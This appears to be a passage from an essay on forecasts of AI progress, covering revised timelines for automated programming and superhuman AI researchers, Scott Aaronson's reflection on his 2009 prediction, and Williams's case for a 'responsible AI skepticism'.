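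The group's dates have moved in both directions. The 2025 scenario centered on 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in August. The sharp revision in November followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so a forecast that depends on this estimate is also quite uncertain.

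Others are also moving their dates earlier. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasters study AI timelines closely, and there is no reason to think that most AI researchers share their views.

### What to conclude from a surprise

Scott Aaronson said in 2009 that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he explains why this was a mistake. He had thought he was simply admitting ignorance, but he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change and had treated "no change" as the safe guess. He now thinks ignorance should never be an excuse for assuming that things will stay the same.

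The enthusiasts' record is mixed. Aaronson notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been incredulous at Aaronson's 2009 answer, also didn't foresee that simply scaling up neural networks would work so well. Ray Kurzweil did expect something like the current boom, but he gave such precise dates that Aaronson couldn't believe his method was sound. In the comments, Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, says he finds Kurzweil's reasoning weak but admits that Kurzweil's predictions have been better than his own.

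Another commenter, the machine learning theorist Misha Belkin, notes that in 2010 researchers thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory suggested that this kind of progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Belkin concludes that they overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that theory rules out further progress, unless the theory comes with a proof whose assumptions match the system in question.

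### Responsible AI skepticism

Williams tries to revise skepticism in light of this record. He begins with three claims that many people in AI now accept: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterward. What he calls "responsible AI skepticism" is the view that these claims are right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed and scale. On this view, AI research may accelerate more gradually, the resulting systems may be more uneven, and society may take longer to change.

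Williams also lists claims that a responsible skeptic should stop making, including that current models are stochastic parrots and that deep learning is about to hit a wall. He says a skeptic also shouldn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could have. He counts Steven Pinker among the responsible skeptics.

Some skeptics' predictions are hard to test. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that "many, many" technical innovations would have to come first. He may be right, and superintelligence is a higher bar than general intelligence. But without a list of those innovations, it is hard to say what result would show that he was wrong.

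One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in human history should start with a low probability. Aaronson's experience shows the weakness of this argument, which is that the same forecast can sound extraordinary or ordinary depending on how it is described. It sounds very unlikely as "the greatest transformation in history will begin by 2028" but not as "a trend that has lasted since 2019 will last two more years." Neither description gives the right starting probability, so the estimate has to depend mostly on evidence about what AI can do.

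Williams concedes that none of the arguments for his position is decisive, so responsible skeptics have to admit that the enthusiasts might be right. His position is easier to defend than the older ones because it rules out less. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say how much slower they expect progress to be. Lifland and colleagues forecast that companies will have superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027, and whether that happens will be an early test.
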